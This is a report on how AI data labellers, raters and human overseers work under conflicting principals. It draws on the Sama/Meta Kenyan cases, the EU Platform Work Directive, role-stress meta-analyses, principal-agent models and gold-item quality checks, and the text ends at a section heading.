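# Role clarity and conflicting principals in data labelling and human oversight of AI

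## Whom do data labellers and human overseers work for?

Data labellers attach meaning to raw material, such as photographs, recordings or text, so that an AI system can learn from it. Human overseers watch an AI system in use and step in when it makes a mistake. A company relies on the judgement of both to make its system behave as the company wants, but these workers frequently have no contract with it. A second firm hires them, a third may run the website where the tasks appear, and a regulator may have its own view of the job's purpose.

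Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from interviews, journalism, union surveys and court papers. These sources are good enough to establish who gives orders to whom, but they contain no measurements of how much a given arrangement helps or harms the work.

### Labelling, rating and overseeing

Driverless cars provide a simple example of labelling. A labeller opens a frame of street video, draws a rectangle round each pedestrian and picks a few attributes from a menu. Large numbers of these frames are used to train a vision system to recognise pedestrians. In a slower version of the task, the labeller assigns every pixel to a class such as road, tree or sidewalk. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 labellers in India, most of whom worked on this kind of material, along with ten people who manage labelling projects and twelve practitioners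 who depend on the results.

In rating, a person evaluates something an AI system has already produced. For example, a lawyer might read a chatbot's answer to a question about a lease, score it against a list of criteria (a rubric) and rewrite the sentence that gives the wrong notice period. The developer can use the scores and corrections to train the next version or test the current one. "Labeller" is a convenient word for this person too, though the literature also uses "annotator" and "rater".

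An overseer monitors a live system. Suppose a food-delivery company's software flags a courier for cheating and blocks his account. He objects, and an employee reviews the data and either lifts the block or lets it stand. A new EU directive includes a right to human review of significant decisions of this kind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The company pays the reviewer, although the review is for the courier's benefit.

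Content moderators decide whether reported posts stay up on a social network. Their work differs from these jobs because they judge what users posted rather than what a machine produced. They are relevant because at least one large vendor, the Kenyan outsourcing firm Sama, has supplied both moderators and labellers to the same client, and because the moderators went to court. Their sworn statements give details about instructions and targets that confidentiality clauses usually keep secret. What is true of moderators may also be true of labellers, but this is an inference from a related occupation.

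### One task on its way down

In the pedestrian frames example, the AI developer is the client. It supplies the footage, decides which objects count and writes the guideline for marking them. It also sets the delivery date and the minimum accuracy. All twelve practitioners in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked data quality and cost as their top two concerns. The client pays another company for a batch of work, and the labeller does not see the invoice.

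That other company is the vendor. The Indian vendors recruit graduates, train them for a few days on each project (when the deadline leaves room for it), lend them a laptop and pay them a fixed salary. They also add their own instruction, a daily target for the number of frames to finish. A team lead may base the target on past projects and the client's deadline, or the vendor may give a sample to its best, an average and its worst performer and take the mean of what they complete. Labellers have no say in the target, and vendors commonly raised it as soon as most people could reach it. One labeller remembered it rising from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, and finally 65. Work returned for correction did not count towards the total.

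The vendor checks the frames three times before sending them to the client. A quality analyst, one for every four or five labellers, checks every attribute in every file. A senior analyst or team lead then checks a random sample of the files the first analyst passed, and a project manager checks once more. The client can still send back the whole batch. According to the interviews, accuracy is usually around 98% by the time the frames leave the vendor, and some labellers said their employers pushed for no errors at all.

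Labellers send their questions up the chain. A labeller who is unsure whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian asks her colleagues, then the analyst, then the team lead. The question goes to the client only if nobody at the vendor can settle it. The reply comes back down the same chain, and information can be lost at any step.

There may also be another company between the workers' employer and the client. In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Sama told Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in Nairobi that it had moderated Facebook content as the subcontractor of another firm, which Meta, Facebook's owner, had engaged. The court remarked that this firm appeared to remain anonymous. Workers in such a chain can also be unaware of who the client is. The moderators in that case swore that their offer letters did not mention Facebook, and that they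 learned whose content they would be judging only when training began.

Only the vendor can formally dismiss a worker, because it signed the employment contract, but a client can cause mass layoffs by ending a project. In April 2026, Sama announced that Meta had given notice on a "major engagement" in Nairobi and that layoffs would affect 1,108 Sama staff, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). By then, Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta and was doing work such as AI data labelling.

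### Crowds, salaries and expert contracts

The vendors in India employ their labellers. Crowdwork, an older and looser arrangement, has no employer. On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, the client, called the requester, posts small tasks with its own instructions, and independent workers pick them up for a fee per task. The platform does little beyond matching the two sides. Some of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed had moved from platforms to firms with salaried labellers because the platforms lacked quality control of their own and engineers did not want to spend their days managing a crowd.

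By 2026, a different kind of intermediary had grown large. Mercor, Surge AI (which runs DataAnnotation) and Scale AI (which runs Outlier) recruit lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists as contractors to work on AI developers' models. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor claims to pay 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages over $130 each. The contractors write difficult prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its answers. They are often better qualified than the people who manage them, but this doesn't seem to give them much influence over the task.

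The news site bianet spoke to two such workers, neither of whom would give a real name. "Victoria", a communications specialist, worked through a broker for a leading AI developer that the article does not name. She said she stayed anonymous because of confidentiality clauses. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and contractors lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled. The rubrics kept changing, and team leads rarely answered requests for clarification; some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. "Deniz" consulted for Yandex, the Russian search company, which pays less but had team leads he trusted. After two years, he and about thirty colleagues learned by email that their project was over.

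Two accounts are thin evidence, and both come from people whose work had ended badly, but a larger group of workers has made similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% of respondents said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union that campaigns on the subject is likely to reach people with grievances, so these percentages may be higher than in the industry as a whole.

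The three arrangements distribute authority roughly as follows. Individual projects vary a good deal.

| | Crowdwork | Salaried labelling firm | Expert contracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | The client | The client; the firm adds training and daily targets | The client and the broker, often as a rubric that changes during the project |
| Who pays the worker | The client, per task, through the platform | The firm, by fixed salary | The broker, by the hour or the task |
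| Who checks | Mostly the client | The firm's analysts in several rounds, then the client | Reviewers who rate finished tasks, then the client |
| Who can end the work | The client, by posting no more tasks; the platform, by closing the account | The firm; in effect also the client, by ending the project | The broker, sometimes by email; in effect also the client |

No single party is certain to hold all four powers in any of the columns. Crowdwork comes closest, and it is also where the client has the least contact with the people it instructs.

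### Principals and roles

A principal is a party on whose behalf someone works and whose wishes that person is meant to carry out, whether or not they have a contract. A labeller's principals include the vendor that pays her and the vendor's client, which may not know she exists.

Three further terms come from research on stress at work. Role clarity means knowing what one is responsible for, how to do it, how others will judge it, and who decides when there is doubt. Role ambiguity is the lack of that knowledge. Role conflict means facing demands that cannot all be met, and it can arise even when the person understands every demand.

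A labeller drawing boxes on street scenes, for example, may face a client that wants care and a vendor that wants speed. The client's guideline requires a tight box around every pedestrian, including those half hidden behind a parked van. The vendor has set a target of 65 frames a day, which she cannot reach at that standard. She has role conflict because she knows what both principals want but cannot satisfy both. Then the project lead posts a message saying that cyclists no longer count as pedestrians, but the written guideline still has the old rule. If she cannot find out which rule the quality analyst will apply, she also has role ambiguity. If she learns that the lead insists on the new rule while the analyst marks by the old one, a second role conflict replaces the ambiguity.

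It doesn't take several principals to produce a conflict. A client that demands both flawless labels and delivery by tomorrow can manage it alone.

One of the Indian labellers described a case of ambiguity to Wang and colleagues. His team was told to label the grass by the roadside and followed the instructions it had. The client rejected the work because the labellers had not separated dry grass from gravel, a rule that was not in the guideline and that they learned of only then. The labeller objected that the two are hard to tell apart in some images, and that the distinction makes no difference to the car when a fence separates it from the verge. His superiors put the objection down to laziness.

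The most exact figures on conflicting demands come from the Nairobi moderators. One swore that moderators were instructed to watch the first 15 and last 15 seconds of each video before deciding, to average no more than 60 seconds per item, and to get through 500 to 1,000 items a day. Another said the working day was eight hours. At 1,000 items, that leaves just under 29 seconds per item, less than the 30 seconds of viewing required for a video, even before any time to decide. A moderator with 1,000 items to review, all of them videos, could not have followed all the instructions. Many items were presumably pictures or text that took less time, and no court has tested these statements at trial, so they illustrate how demands can conflict but show little about how often moderators faced such conflicts.

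Overseers can be in the same position. The employee who reviews the blocked courier's account may have a manager who wants cases closed quickly and a legal duty to review the decision properly. If nobody has told her whether she may overrule the software on her own authority, her role is also ambiguous.

### Who is the employer?

When a worker has two principals, the law may not clearly identify either as her employer. Kenyan courts have been considering this question since 2023 and have not settled it.

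The dispute began when Sama told its Facebook moderators in January 2023 that it was leaving the moderation business and that they would lose their jobs. Forty-three of them sued Sama, two Meta companies and Majorel, a vendor that was recruiting moderators for the same client. They argued that Meta employed them because it controlled their work. One moderator swore that Meta determined the training materials, the moderation software, the standards of work, the number of moderators, their pay and the psychological support. Meta replied that the employment contracts named Sama and that it was not a party to them. In outsourced labelling, the company that writes the instructions is usually different from the company that signs the employment contract.

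In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya agreed with the workers. Meta was the principal employer and Sama merely its agent and manager; Meta owned the job, and it did not matter whether it had provided that job directly or indirectly, as Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* summarised the ruling. ("Principal employer" is a legal label, narrower than "principal" in the sense above.)

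Kenya's Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in September 2024, in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). It found that the judge had reached final conclusions on contested facts at an interim stage, before both sides had presented their evidence. The court left the question of employment for trial and did not say that the judge was wrong about Meta. In a separate decision it held that Meta can be sued in Kenya, as The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* explains. Meta therefore has to answer the claim, but no judgment now in force makes it anyone's employer.

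Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination on an affidavit. The order did not decide who employed the moderators, so allAfrica's *Kenya* overstates it by presenting it as a ruling in their favour. When the case returned to court on 19 October 2026, it had more than 180 petitioners, and their claims had not yet been established, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). A month later, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) still described Meta's responsibility for people it never formally employed as an open question. Thirty other former moderators have meanwhile filed a separate suit against Meta and Sama, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

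American lawsuits against the expert brokers raise the more basic question of whether the workers have an employer at all. Contractors argue that the brokers treat them as independent businesses but manage them like staff. bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, and that Surge AI faces similar claims. The Scale AI settlement does not decide whether the contractors were employees.

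The European Union has tried to answer this question through legislation. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts and authorities must presume that the person is an employee, whatever the contract says, unless the platform proves otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), for relationships that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. Platforms must also explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, which would give workers one part of role clarity, knowing how they will be judged.

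Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. By late November, three had done so and eight, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Four had done so by the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which relays a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published a work plan, and a few already had rules in force that covered some of the requirements. The European Commission can take states that missed the deadline to court.

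The directive's definition of a platform includes services that organise paid work done entirely online, provided that they use automated monitoring or decision-making, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. On that reading, a labelling platform with workers in Warsaw or Lisbon would probably qualify. Labellers in Nairobi or Bangalore are not covered, because the directive applies only to work performed in the EU. Its presumption of employment applies only between the platform and the worker. Where intermediaries are involved, a separate duty of equal treatment applies, and states may add joint liability. Poland's draft law would go further and extend the presumption to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). An AI developer that writes the rubric and buys the finished ratings from a broker would not become the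 rater's employer through the directive's presumption alone.

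## Does work suffer when a role is unclear or its demands conflict?

Henri Fayol, who ran a French mining company, wrote in 1916 that an employee should take orders for any given action from only one superior, a rule that became known as unity of command. Giving a labeller both a client's guideline and a vendor's daily target breaks this rule.

Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked employees, mostly in ordinary jobs such as nursing, sales and management, whether their duties are clear and their orders compatible, and have compared the answers with how well the same people perform. Economists have used mathematical models of hypothetical workers to study how a person divides her effort when several parties reward her, or when an employer rewards only part of her job. Applying either body of work to labelling or oversight means extending it from other occupations, and some of it fits poorly.

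### Roles as other people's expectations

Robert Kahn and colleagues gave the subject its vocabulary in *Organizational Stress* (1964). They described a job as a set of expectations that other people send to whoever holds it. These senders include the boss, but also colleagues, customers and anyone else who depends on the work. Role conflict then comes in four kinds, which *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* tried to turn into separate scales. The examples here come from labelling:

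- Intrasender conflict: one person makes demands that don't fit together. A client tells raters to reward short answers, then complains that the answers they approved leave things out.
- Intersender conflict: two people make demands that don't fit together. The client wants tight boxes and the vendor wants 65 frames a day.
- Interrole conflict: two of a person's roles collide. A labeller's night shift overlaps with looking after her children.
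- Person-role conflict: the job requires something the person thinks is wrong. A lawyer has to give full marks to an answer that satisfies the rubric but would mislead a tenant.

In a pilot with 65 people, the answers fell into only three interpretable groups, so respondents apparently don't separate the four kinds of conflict as neatly as theorists do. Only intersender conflict requires more than one principal, but most studies report a single score that mixes all the kinds together, which makes their results harder to apply to labellers.

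The score usually comes from a questionnaire by Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970), in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations*. They started from unity of command, the rule that each employee takes orders from only one superior, and expected people whose organisations broke it to report more conflict. The questionnaire has six statements about ambiguity and eight about conflict, according to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a guide for child welfare agencies. Respondents use a seven-point scale to rate how well each statement fits their job. In McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a version for students, the statements about ambiguity include "I know exactly what is expected of me" and "I feel certain how I will be evaluated for a raise or promotion". Agreeing with these lowers the ambiguity score. The statements about conflict include "I work with two or more groups who operate quite differently"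 and "I work on unnecessary things".

A labeller who works between a client and a vendor could agree with the statement about two groups on her first day, whether or not the groups' demands clash. Unnecessary work is also not a conflict in the ordinary sense. The conflict scale seems to measure a good deal of general irritation with the job.

Rizzo and colleagues found that the two sets of statements measured independent things in their sample of managers. But *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) pooled 47 later samples and found that people who reported more ambiguity also tended to report more conflict. The correlation was 0.27, or 0.42 after correction for imperfect measurement.

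### How much worse do people perform?

Jackson and Schuler found about 200 articles on the two scales, 96 of which reported enough detail to pool. Tubre and Collins (2000) repeated the analysis for performance alone, with more samples, in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) is the largest performance review with published detail. It covers 169 samples and 35,265 employees, though not every sample measured both stressors.

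All three adjust the raw correlations upward in size because unreliable questionnaires and performance ratings make a real association look weaker than it is. The correction can be large. Jackson and Schuler's correlation between ambiguity and self-rated performance strengthens from −0.24 to −0.37. The table gives the corrected figures, where a negative number means that people who reported more ambiguity or conflict tended to perform worse.

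| Meta-analysis | How the studies measured performance | Samples (ambiguity / conflict) | Ambiguity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Schuler | Objective records, such as sales | 9 / 3 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Jackson and Schuler | Ratings by others | 17 / 14 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Jackson and Schuler | Self-ratings | 11 / 7 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Tubre and Collins | All measures | 74 / 54 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
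| Gilboa and colleagues | All measures | 114 / 112 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and performance is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 43 in 100 employees whose roles are less clear than the median perform better than the median, compared with about 57 in 100 of those with clearer roles. Differences in ambiguity account for roughly 4% of the differences in performance (0.21 squared). For role conflict, with a correlation of −0.07, the corresponding figures are about 48 and 52 in 100, and conflict accounts for about 0.5% of the differences in performance.

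A vendor with a thousand labellers might still care about a shift from 43 to 57, if ambiguity causes it. Tubre and Collins concluded that researchers shouldn't dismiss ambiguity as unimportant for performance, but they called the correlation between conflict and performance negligible. Earlier reviewers were less convinced that ambiguity matters. Fisher and Gitelson (1983), in *A meta-analysis of the correlates of role conflict and ambiguity*, pooled 43 studies after a decade of unclear results and, by Jackson and Schuler's account, still found the literature contradictory. Abramis (1994), in *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, found only a very weak link between ambiguity and worse performance.

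The correlations also vary widely around the average. Gilboa and colleagues estimate that in 90% of settings the true correlation lies between −0.44 and −0.04 for ambiguity, and between −0.28 and 0.08 for conflict. Ambiguity is therefore a serious problem in some workplaces and a trivial one in others, and the reviewers could only partly determine which. Ambiguity had a correlation of −0.34 with quantity of work and −0.22 with quality, while conflict had correlations of −0.25 and −0.16. These estimates rest on few samples, but they are the closest this literature comes to measuring speed and accuracy, a labelling firm's two concerns.

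A newer meta-analysis, led by Gargi Sawhney of Auburn University, appeared in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in 2026. It covers research from 1964 to 2024, according to HR Dive, a trade publication, and adds role overload, which means having too much to do. Ambiguity again came out as the most harmful of the three. HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* reports 515 studies and nearly 800,000 workers. People Matters also reports 515 studies but nearly 80,000 workers, so one of them probably added or dropped a zero.

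HCAMag also reports that ambiguity is responsible for 80.7% of the decline in task performance. The figure is probably ambiguity's share of the differences in performance that the three stressors explain together. It can't mean that clear roles would get rid of four-fifths of bad work, because every earlier estimate is far lower. If all three stressors together explained 6% of the differences in performance, ambiguity's share would be just under 5%, close to what Tubre and Collins found.

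### Why conflict looks less harmful

Contradictory orders matter surprisingly little. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a person with conflicting demands at least knows what they are and can negotiate, for example by asking one sender to wait or getting both to agree on priorities. Someone who doesn't know what anyone wants can't do this. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it before looking at the data and had no measure of negotiation to test it.

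When there are several principals, a more important possibility is that the low correlations reflect who judges performance. In most of these studies, the judge is a supervisor or the employee herself. Suppose a labeller resolves the conflict between tight boxes and 65 frames by drawing sloppy boxes quickly. The client would receive worse data, but a study that measured performance by the vendor's frame count would find that role conflict had done no harm. The low correlations are therefore compatible with conflict that badly harms whichever principal isn't doing the rating. The choice of supervisor also makes a difference. Gilboa and colleagues use an estimate of 0.52 for the reliability of one supervisor's rating when a second rates the same person. After adjusting for this, they put the correlation between conflict and supervisors' ratings at −0.15, not far from the −0.24 for ambiguity.

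Part of the gap between conflict and ambiguity also comes from the questionnaire. In studies that used Rizzo and colleagues' scale, the uncorrected correlation with performance was −0.06 for conflict and −0.18 for ambiguity. In studies that used other scales, the correlations were −0.17 and −0.23, so conflict looked almost as bad as ambiguity.

However, Gilboa and colleagues also found that more conflict went with slightly *better* performance when they held ambiguity and overload constant. Perhaps supervisors give the most demands, including incompatible ones, to the people they rely on, and those people do well as long as their duties are clear. The reviewers suggest something similar about overload. If that is what happened, the positive figure reflects who gets the conflicting demands and is weak evidence about their effect.

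Remedies also seem to help more with ambiguity than with conflict. In Jackson and Schuler's data, workplaces with more written rules had much less ambiguity (−0.49) but only slightly less conflict (−0.11). Time in the job went with slightly lower ambiguity (−0.16) but had almost no association with conflict (0.02). People gradually learn what others expect of them, but this doesn't resolve disagreements between their bosses. Feedback from others had the strongest association with low ambiguity (−0.58) and a weaker one with low conflict (−0.31).

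Jackson and Schuler cite Organ and Greene's finding that written rules increased role conflict among employees who already had professional norms, presumably because the rules required something their training didn't. Lawyers and programmers who rate chatbot answers by a rubric may have this problem, though a graduate on her first labelling job probably doesn't.

### What surveys leave open

Almost all these studies surveyed people once, so they can't establish whether unclear roles cause poor work or poor work makes roles feel unclear. Jackson and Schuler describe an experiment that gives some evidence for the second. Barry Staw manipulated what participants heard about their own performance, and those who believed they had done badly were more likely to describe the situation as ambiguous. Feedback alone can therefore produce correlations like those in the surveys, which may explain why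 the correlation was −0.37 for self-ratings and −0.10 for objective records. A labeller whose batch is rejected may well decide, perhaps correctly, that the guideline was unclear.

A few studies questioned people twice, and these supported the view that role ambiguity and conflict come before dissatisfaction. Both stressors have correlations of nearly −0.5 with job satisfaction, a far stronger relationship than any in the table. But people can apparently dislike a confusing job for years and still do it adequately.

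Researchers have also argued about the questionnaire since the early 1980s. The statements about ambiguity are mostly positive ("I know...") and the ones about conflict mostly negative. Tracy and Johnson found that respondents distinguished more clearly between comfortable and stressful statements than between ambiguity and conflict. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* found a different bias among 540 respondents in five samples. They shaded their answers about ambiguity, but not about conflict, towards what sounds good. It is more embarrassing to admit not knowing one's own responsibilities than to complain about contradictory bosses. Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales*, a later attempt to fix such problems, have six statements for each stressor, half of them reversed.

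Experiments avoid some of this, because the researcher decides who gets the ambiguous situation. Jackson and Schuler describe one in which Smith planted a silent member in groups playing twenty questions. These groups performed worse and enjoyed the game less than groups without a silent member, even when Smith had warned them that this person was always quiet. Shalit reviewed 75 laboratory studies and found better performance where the situation was less ambiguous. An outside judge rated the ambiguity, so participants' embarrassment and bad moods couldn't distort the measure.

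Shalit's review is probably more relevant to labelling than the surveys are, because it concerns unclear tasks. A survey respondent with an unclear *role* may still know how to do each task, whereas a labeller who cannot tell whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian has an unclear task. Jackson and Schuler, however, suspected that unclear and conflicting roles do the most harm in jobs that depend on dealing with other people, which are usually higher up the organisation, and less in jobs where a person mainly works on the task itself. By that reasoning, labellers should suffer less than managers. Both views can be true if unclear instructions hurt labellers a great deal and uncertainty about the rest of their role hurts them little.

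### Several principals, one agent

Psychologists treat conflicting demands mainly as a source of stress, while economists ask which demand the worker will meet. *Common Agency* (1986), by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, examines the case in which an agent, the economists' word for the person who does the work, has several principals.

Their assumptions are strict. The principals can't see how hard the agent works, but they all see the result, which depends partly on luck. They care about average gains, not risk. Each offers the agent a reward that depends on the result, without coordinating with the others. The agent knows every offer, adds them up, and chooses the effort that suits her best, or turns the work down.

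Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together pay the minimum needed to produce whatever effort the agent makes. They also proved that this is the effort the principals would have chosen as a united group only if such a group could get the ideal effort as cheaply as if it could watch her work. That condition usually fails when the agent dislikes risk, because rewards that depend on luck then cost the principals extra.

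A simplified version, which Avinash Dixit used in the 1990s to explain why government agencies have such weak incentives, shows the size of the problem. Suppose the result equals the agent's effort *a* plus random noise with variance σ². Effort costs her *ka*²/2, where *k* measures how quickly it becomes tiring. Her dislike of risk is measured by *r*. Principal *i* gains *b*ᵢ from each unit of the result and pays her a rate of βᵢ for it. *B* is the sum of all the gains, and β is the sum of all the rates. She responds only to the total rate, and chooses *a* = β/*k*.

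If the principals act as one, the best total rate is

β = *B* / (1 + *rkσ*²)

If *n* principals act separately, it is

β = *B* / (1 + *n* · *rkσ*²)

When *rkσ*² equals 1, two united principals pay her half of what the result is worth to them. Acting separately, they pay a third, and three separate principals pay a quarter. She works less hard as the share falls, even though the principals value her work just as much. Separate principals free-ride on each other. Each is reluctant to raise his rate because he would have to compensate her for all of the risk this adds to her income, while the others would share the benefit of her extra effort.

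The principals may want different things. A principal who loses from her effort has a negative *b*, which makes *B* smaller, and he may offer to pay her to do less. A vendor on a fixed fee could be in this position when its client wants slow, careful work.

### When an employer counts only part of the work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom instead modelled a single principal and an agent with several tasks, some harder to measure than others. The agent again dislikes risk. She receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit, and she decides privately how to divide her attention.

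Take two tasks. Task 1 is finishing frames, which the employer can count with some error of variance σ². Task 2 is taking care over the half-hidden pedestrian, which it can't measure at all. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more of each is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as she does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much doing more of one makes the other harder. The best rate to pay for each frame is

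α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² · (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

In the top line, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of care she gives up for each additional frame, so the employer should subtract the value of that care from the value of the frame before setting the rate. If speed and care don't compete, *C*₁₂ is zero and nothing needs subtracting. If the lost care is worth as much as the frame, the best rate is zero. If it is worth more, the employer would do better to charge her for each frame, which in practice means slowing her down.

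The formula applies only if she takes some care even when nobody rewards it, as most people do, at least for a while. Holmström and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for work that is worthless without the unmeasured part. If both tasks draw on the same attention, and she doesn't mind giving a certain amount of it for a fixed wage, then the fixed wage is better than paying any rate for the measured task. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore neglects whatever the tests leave out.

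Multitask incentives can look just like role conflict to the worker, even when there is only one principal. For example, an employer may sincerely want both speed and care but pay for speed, so workers deliver speed.

### What to expect in labelling and oversight

Given these results, unclear instructions should lower label quality, probably by more than the survey correlations suggest, because labelling resembles Shalit's laboratory tasks more than a manager's job. Experiments that vary the instructions test this directly. Better guidelines should reduce ambiguity but do little when a client and a vendor want different things, and they may annoy experts whose professional judgement differs from the rubric. The harm from conflicting demands should appear mainly in whatever the principal who rates the work doesn't measure, so a vendor's own accuracy figures are a poor way to detect it.

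Where pay or job security depends on the number of items completed, care will probably decline first on the attributes where checkers are least likely to notice a lapse. The Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied check every file, so they measure some of the care that item counts miss. But a checker who easily spots a missing box may not notice that the labeller guessed a distant pedestrian's age.

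There is a little direct evidence on role clarity for overseers, but none that measures its effect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that grades student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases or for the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make. Participants wanted four things, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. Some of their uncertainty was deliberate, because the instructions had encouraged them to think about different approaches, and the workshops didn't compare clear roles with unclear ones.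 Still, the participants were experts in the subject, overseeing work they used to do themselves, and they were unsure how to oversee it.

Several of the theories' assumptions fail in this kind of work, and they fail in different ways.

Both economic models assume that the agent knows what each principal will reward. A labeller may not know who the client is, let alone what it values. The team that had to separate dry grass from gravel learned of the rule when the client rejected their work. An incentive can't affect behaviour until the person knows about it. The models leave out role ambiguity, so they can't describe a labeller who is willing to do what the client wants but hasn't been told what that is.

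Common agency also assumes that each principal makes the agent its own offer. On a labelling project, the vendor generally decides how much of the client's wishes to pass on as pay, targets and warnings, so the prediction of weak incentives may be wrong. A vendor with sole control over wages can create very strong incentives for whatever it measures, which makes the multitask model the better guide to salaried labelling firms. Common agency fits better where the client and the platform can each penalise the same worker. On crowdwork platforms, for example, the client can reject the work and the platform can close the account.

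In the models, the agent's right to refuse gives her some protection, because principals announce their terms in advance and have to compensate her for risk, or she will go elsewhere. In "Victoria's" case, the client changed the terms after she had started. Someone with few alternatives may put up with that for a long time. A client or broker who doesn't have to compensate workers for risk has less reason to keep penalties moderate, so real penalties may be much harsher than those calculated from the formulas.

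Gilboa and colleagues' explanation for the mild effects of role conflict also depends on negotiation. An office worker can ask both bosses which report they want first. A labeller in Bangalore can question the client only through her team lead, and an anonymous crowdworker may have no one to ask. If negotiation makes conflict tolerable in ordinary jobs, conflict should do more damage in labelling than the figures of −0.07 or −0.10 indicate, but no one appears to have measured whether it does.

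Short contracts are another reason the psychological findings may not apply to labelling. The employees in Gilboa and colleagues' review held regular jobs, mostly with organisations in English-speaking countries, and had time to learn what their supervisors wanted. A labelling project may end before its workers learn this, and the next client starts with a new guideline. Jackson and Schuler found a small association between time in the job and role clarity, but it could disappear in such work, even among people who have been labelling for years.

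Overseers usually have steadier employment and know who their employer is, but their work lacks a visible result. In both economic models, the principals see the outcome, even if luck distorts it. When an employee wrongly leaves a courier's account blocked, her manager sees a closed case, and nobody may find out about the error unless the courier appeals again. A regulator who wants careful reviews plays no part in paying her and has little information about her work. The regulator depends on the care she would take anyway and on the employer giving her enough time to take it.

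## How is the quality of labels measured?

A client that hires labellers doesn't already know the right label for every item, so it has to judge their work indirectly. It can check a few items whose answers it does know, compare labellers with one another or with their own earlier choices, ask an expert, or train a model on the labels and test the model. All of these methods miss some problems, and most of them miss a conflict between two principals.

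The studies in this section measured labelling itself, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from other occupations. However, most come from universities, where the labellers were often students or the researchers themselves.

### Gold items

A gold item is one with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work. A labeller who can't tell which items are gold has to take the same care over all of them, so her score on the gold items estimates her accuracy on the rest. Gold items catch random clicking, misread instructions and lapses of attention.

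In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), 22 people sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji into Perfect, Clear, Cloudy or Obscured, by how much of the mountain they could see. About one in ten of the pictures they were shown was a gold picture, which already had a reference label. Only 49.1% of votes on the gold pictures matched the reference, but 95.4% were at most one class away. When the reference was Cloudy, 59% of votes were for Obscured and 21% for Cloudy. When so many people miss the same gold items in the same direction, they probably draw the line between two classes differently from whoever wrote the answers, since carelessness would produce more scattered mistakes.

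Gold scores are also misleading if the gold items don't resemble the rest of the work. Two of the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) raised this problem. Easy items are convenient as gold because nobody disputes their answers, but they are a poor test of how a labeller handles hard ones.

Labellers can disagree even about items that seem easy. In the project described in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers picked 12 items as quality controls because an earlier group of labellers had agreed on them unanimously, but the new labellers disagreed about those too.

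Some test items are constructed so that the correct answer is known without an expert. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and some of the pairs were identical. Such items test little more than whether labellers are paying attention.

Gold scores and the 98% accuracy that the Indian labelling firms reported also depend on whose answers count as correct. If a vendor writes the answers, a high score shows that the labellers follow the vendor.

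### Agreement and chance

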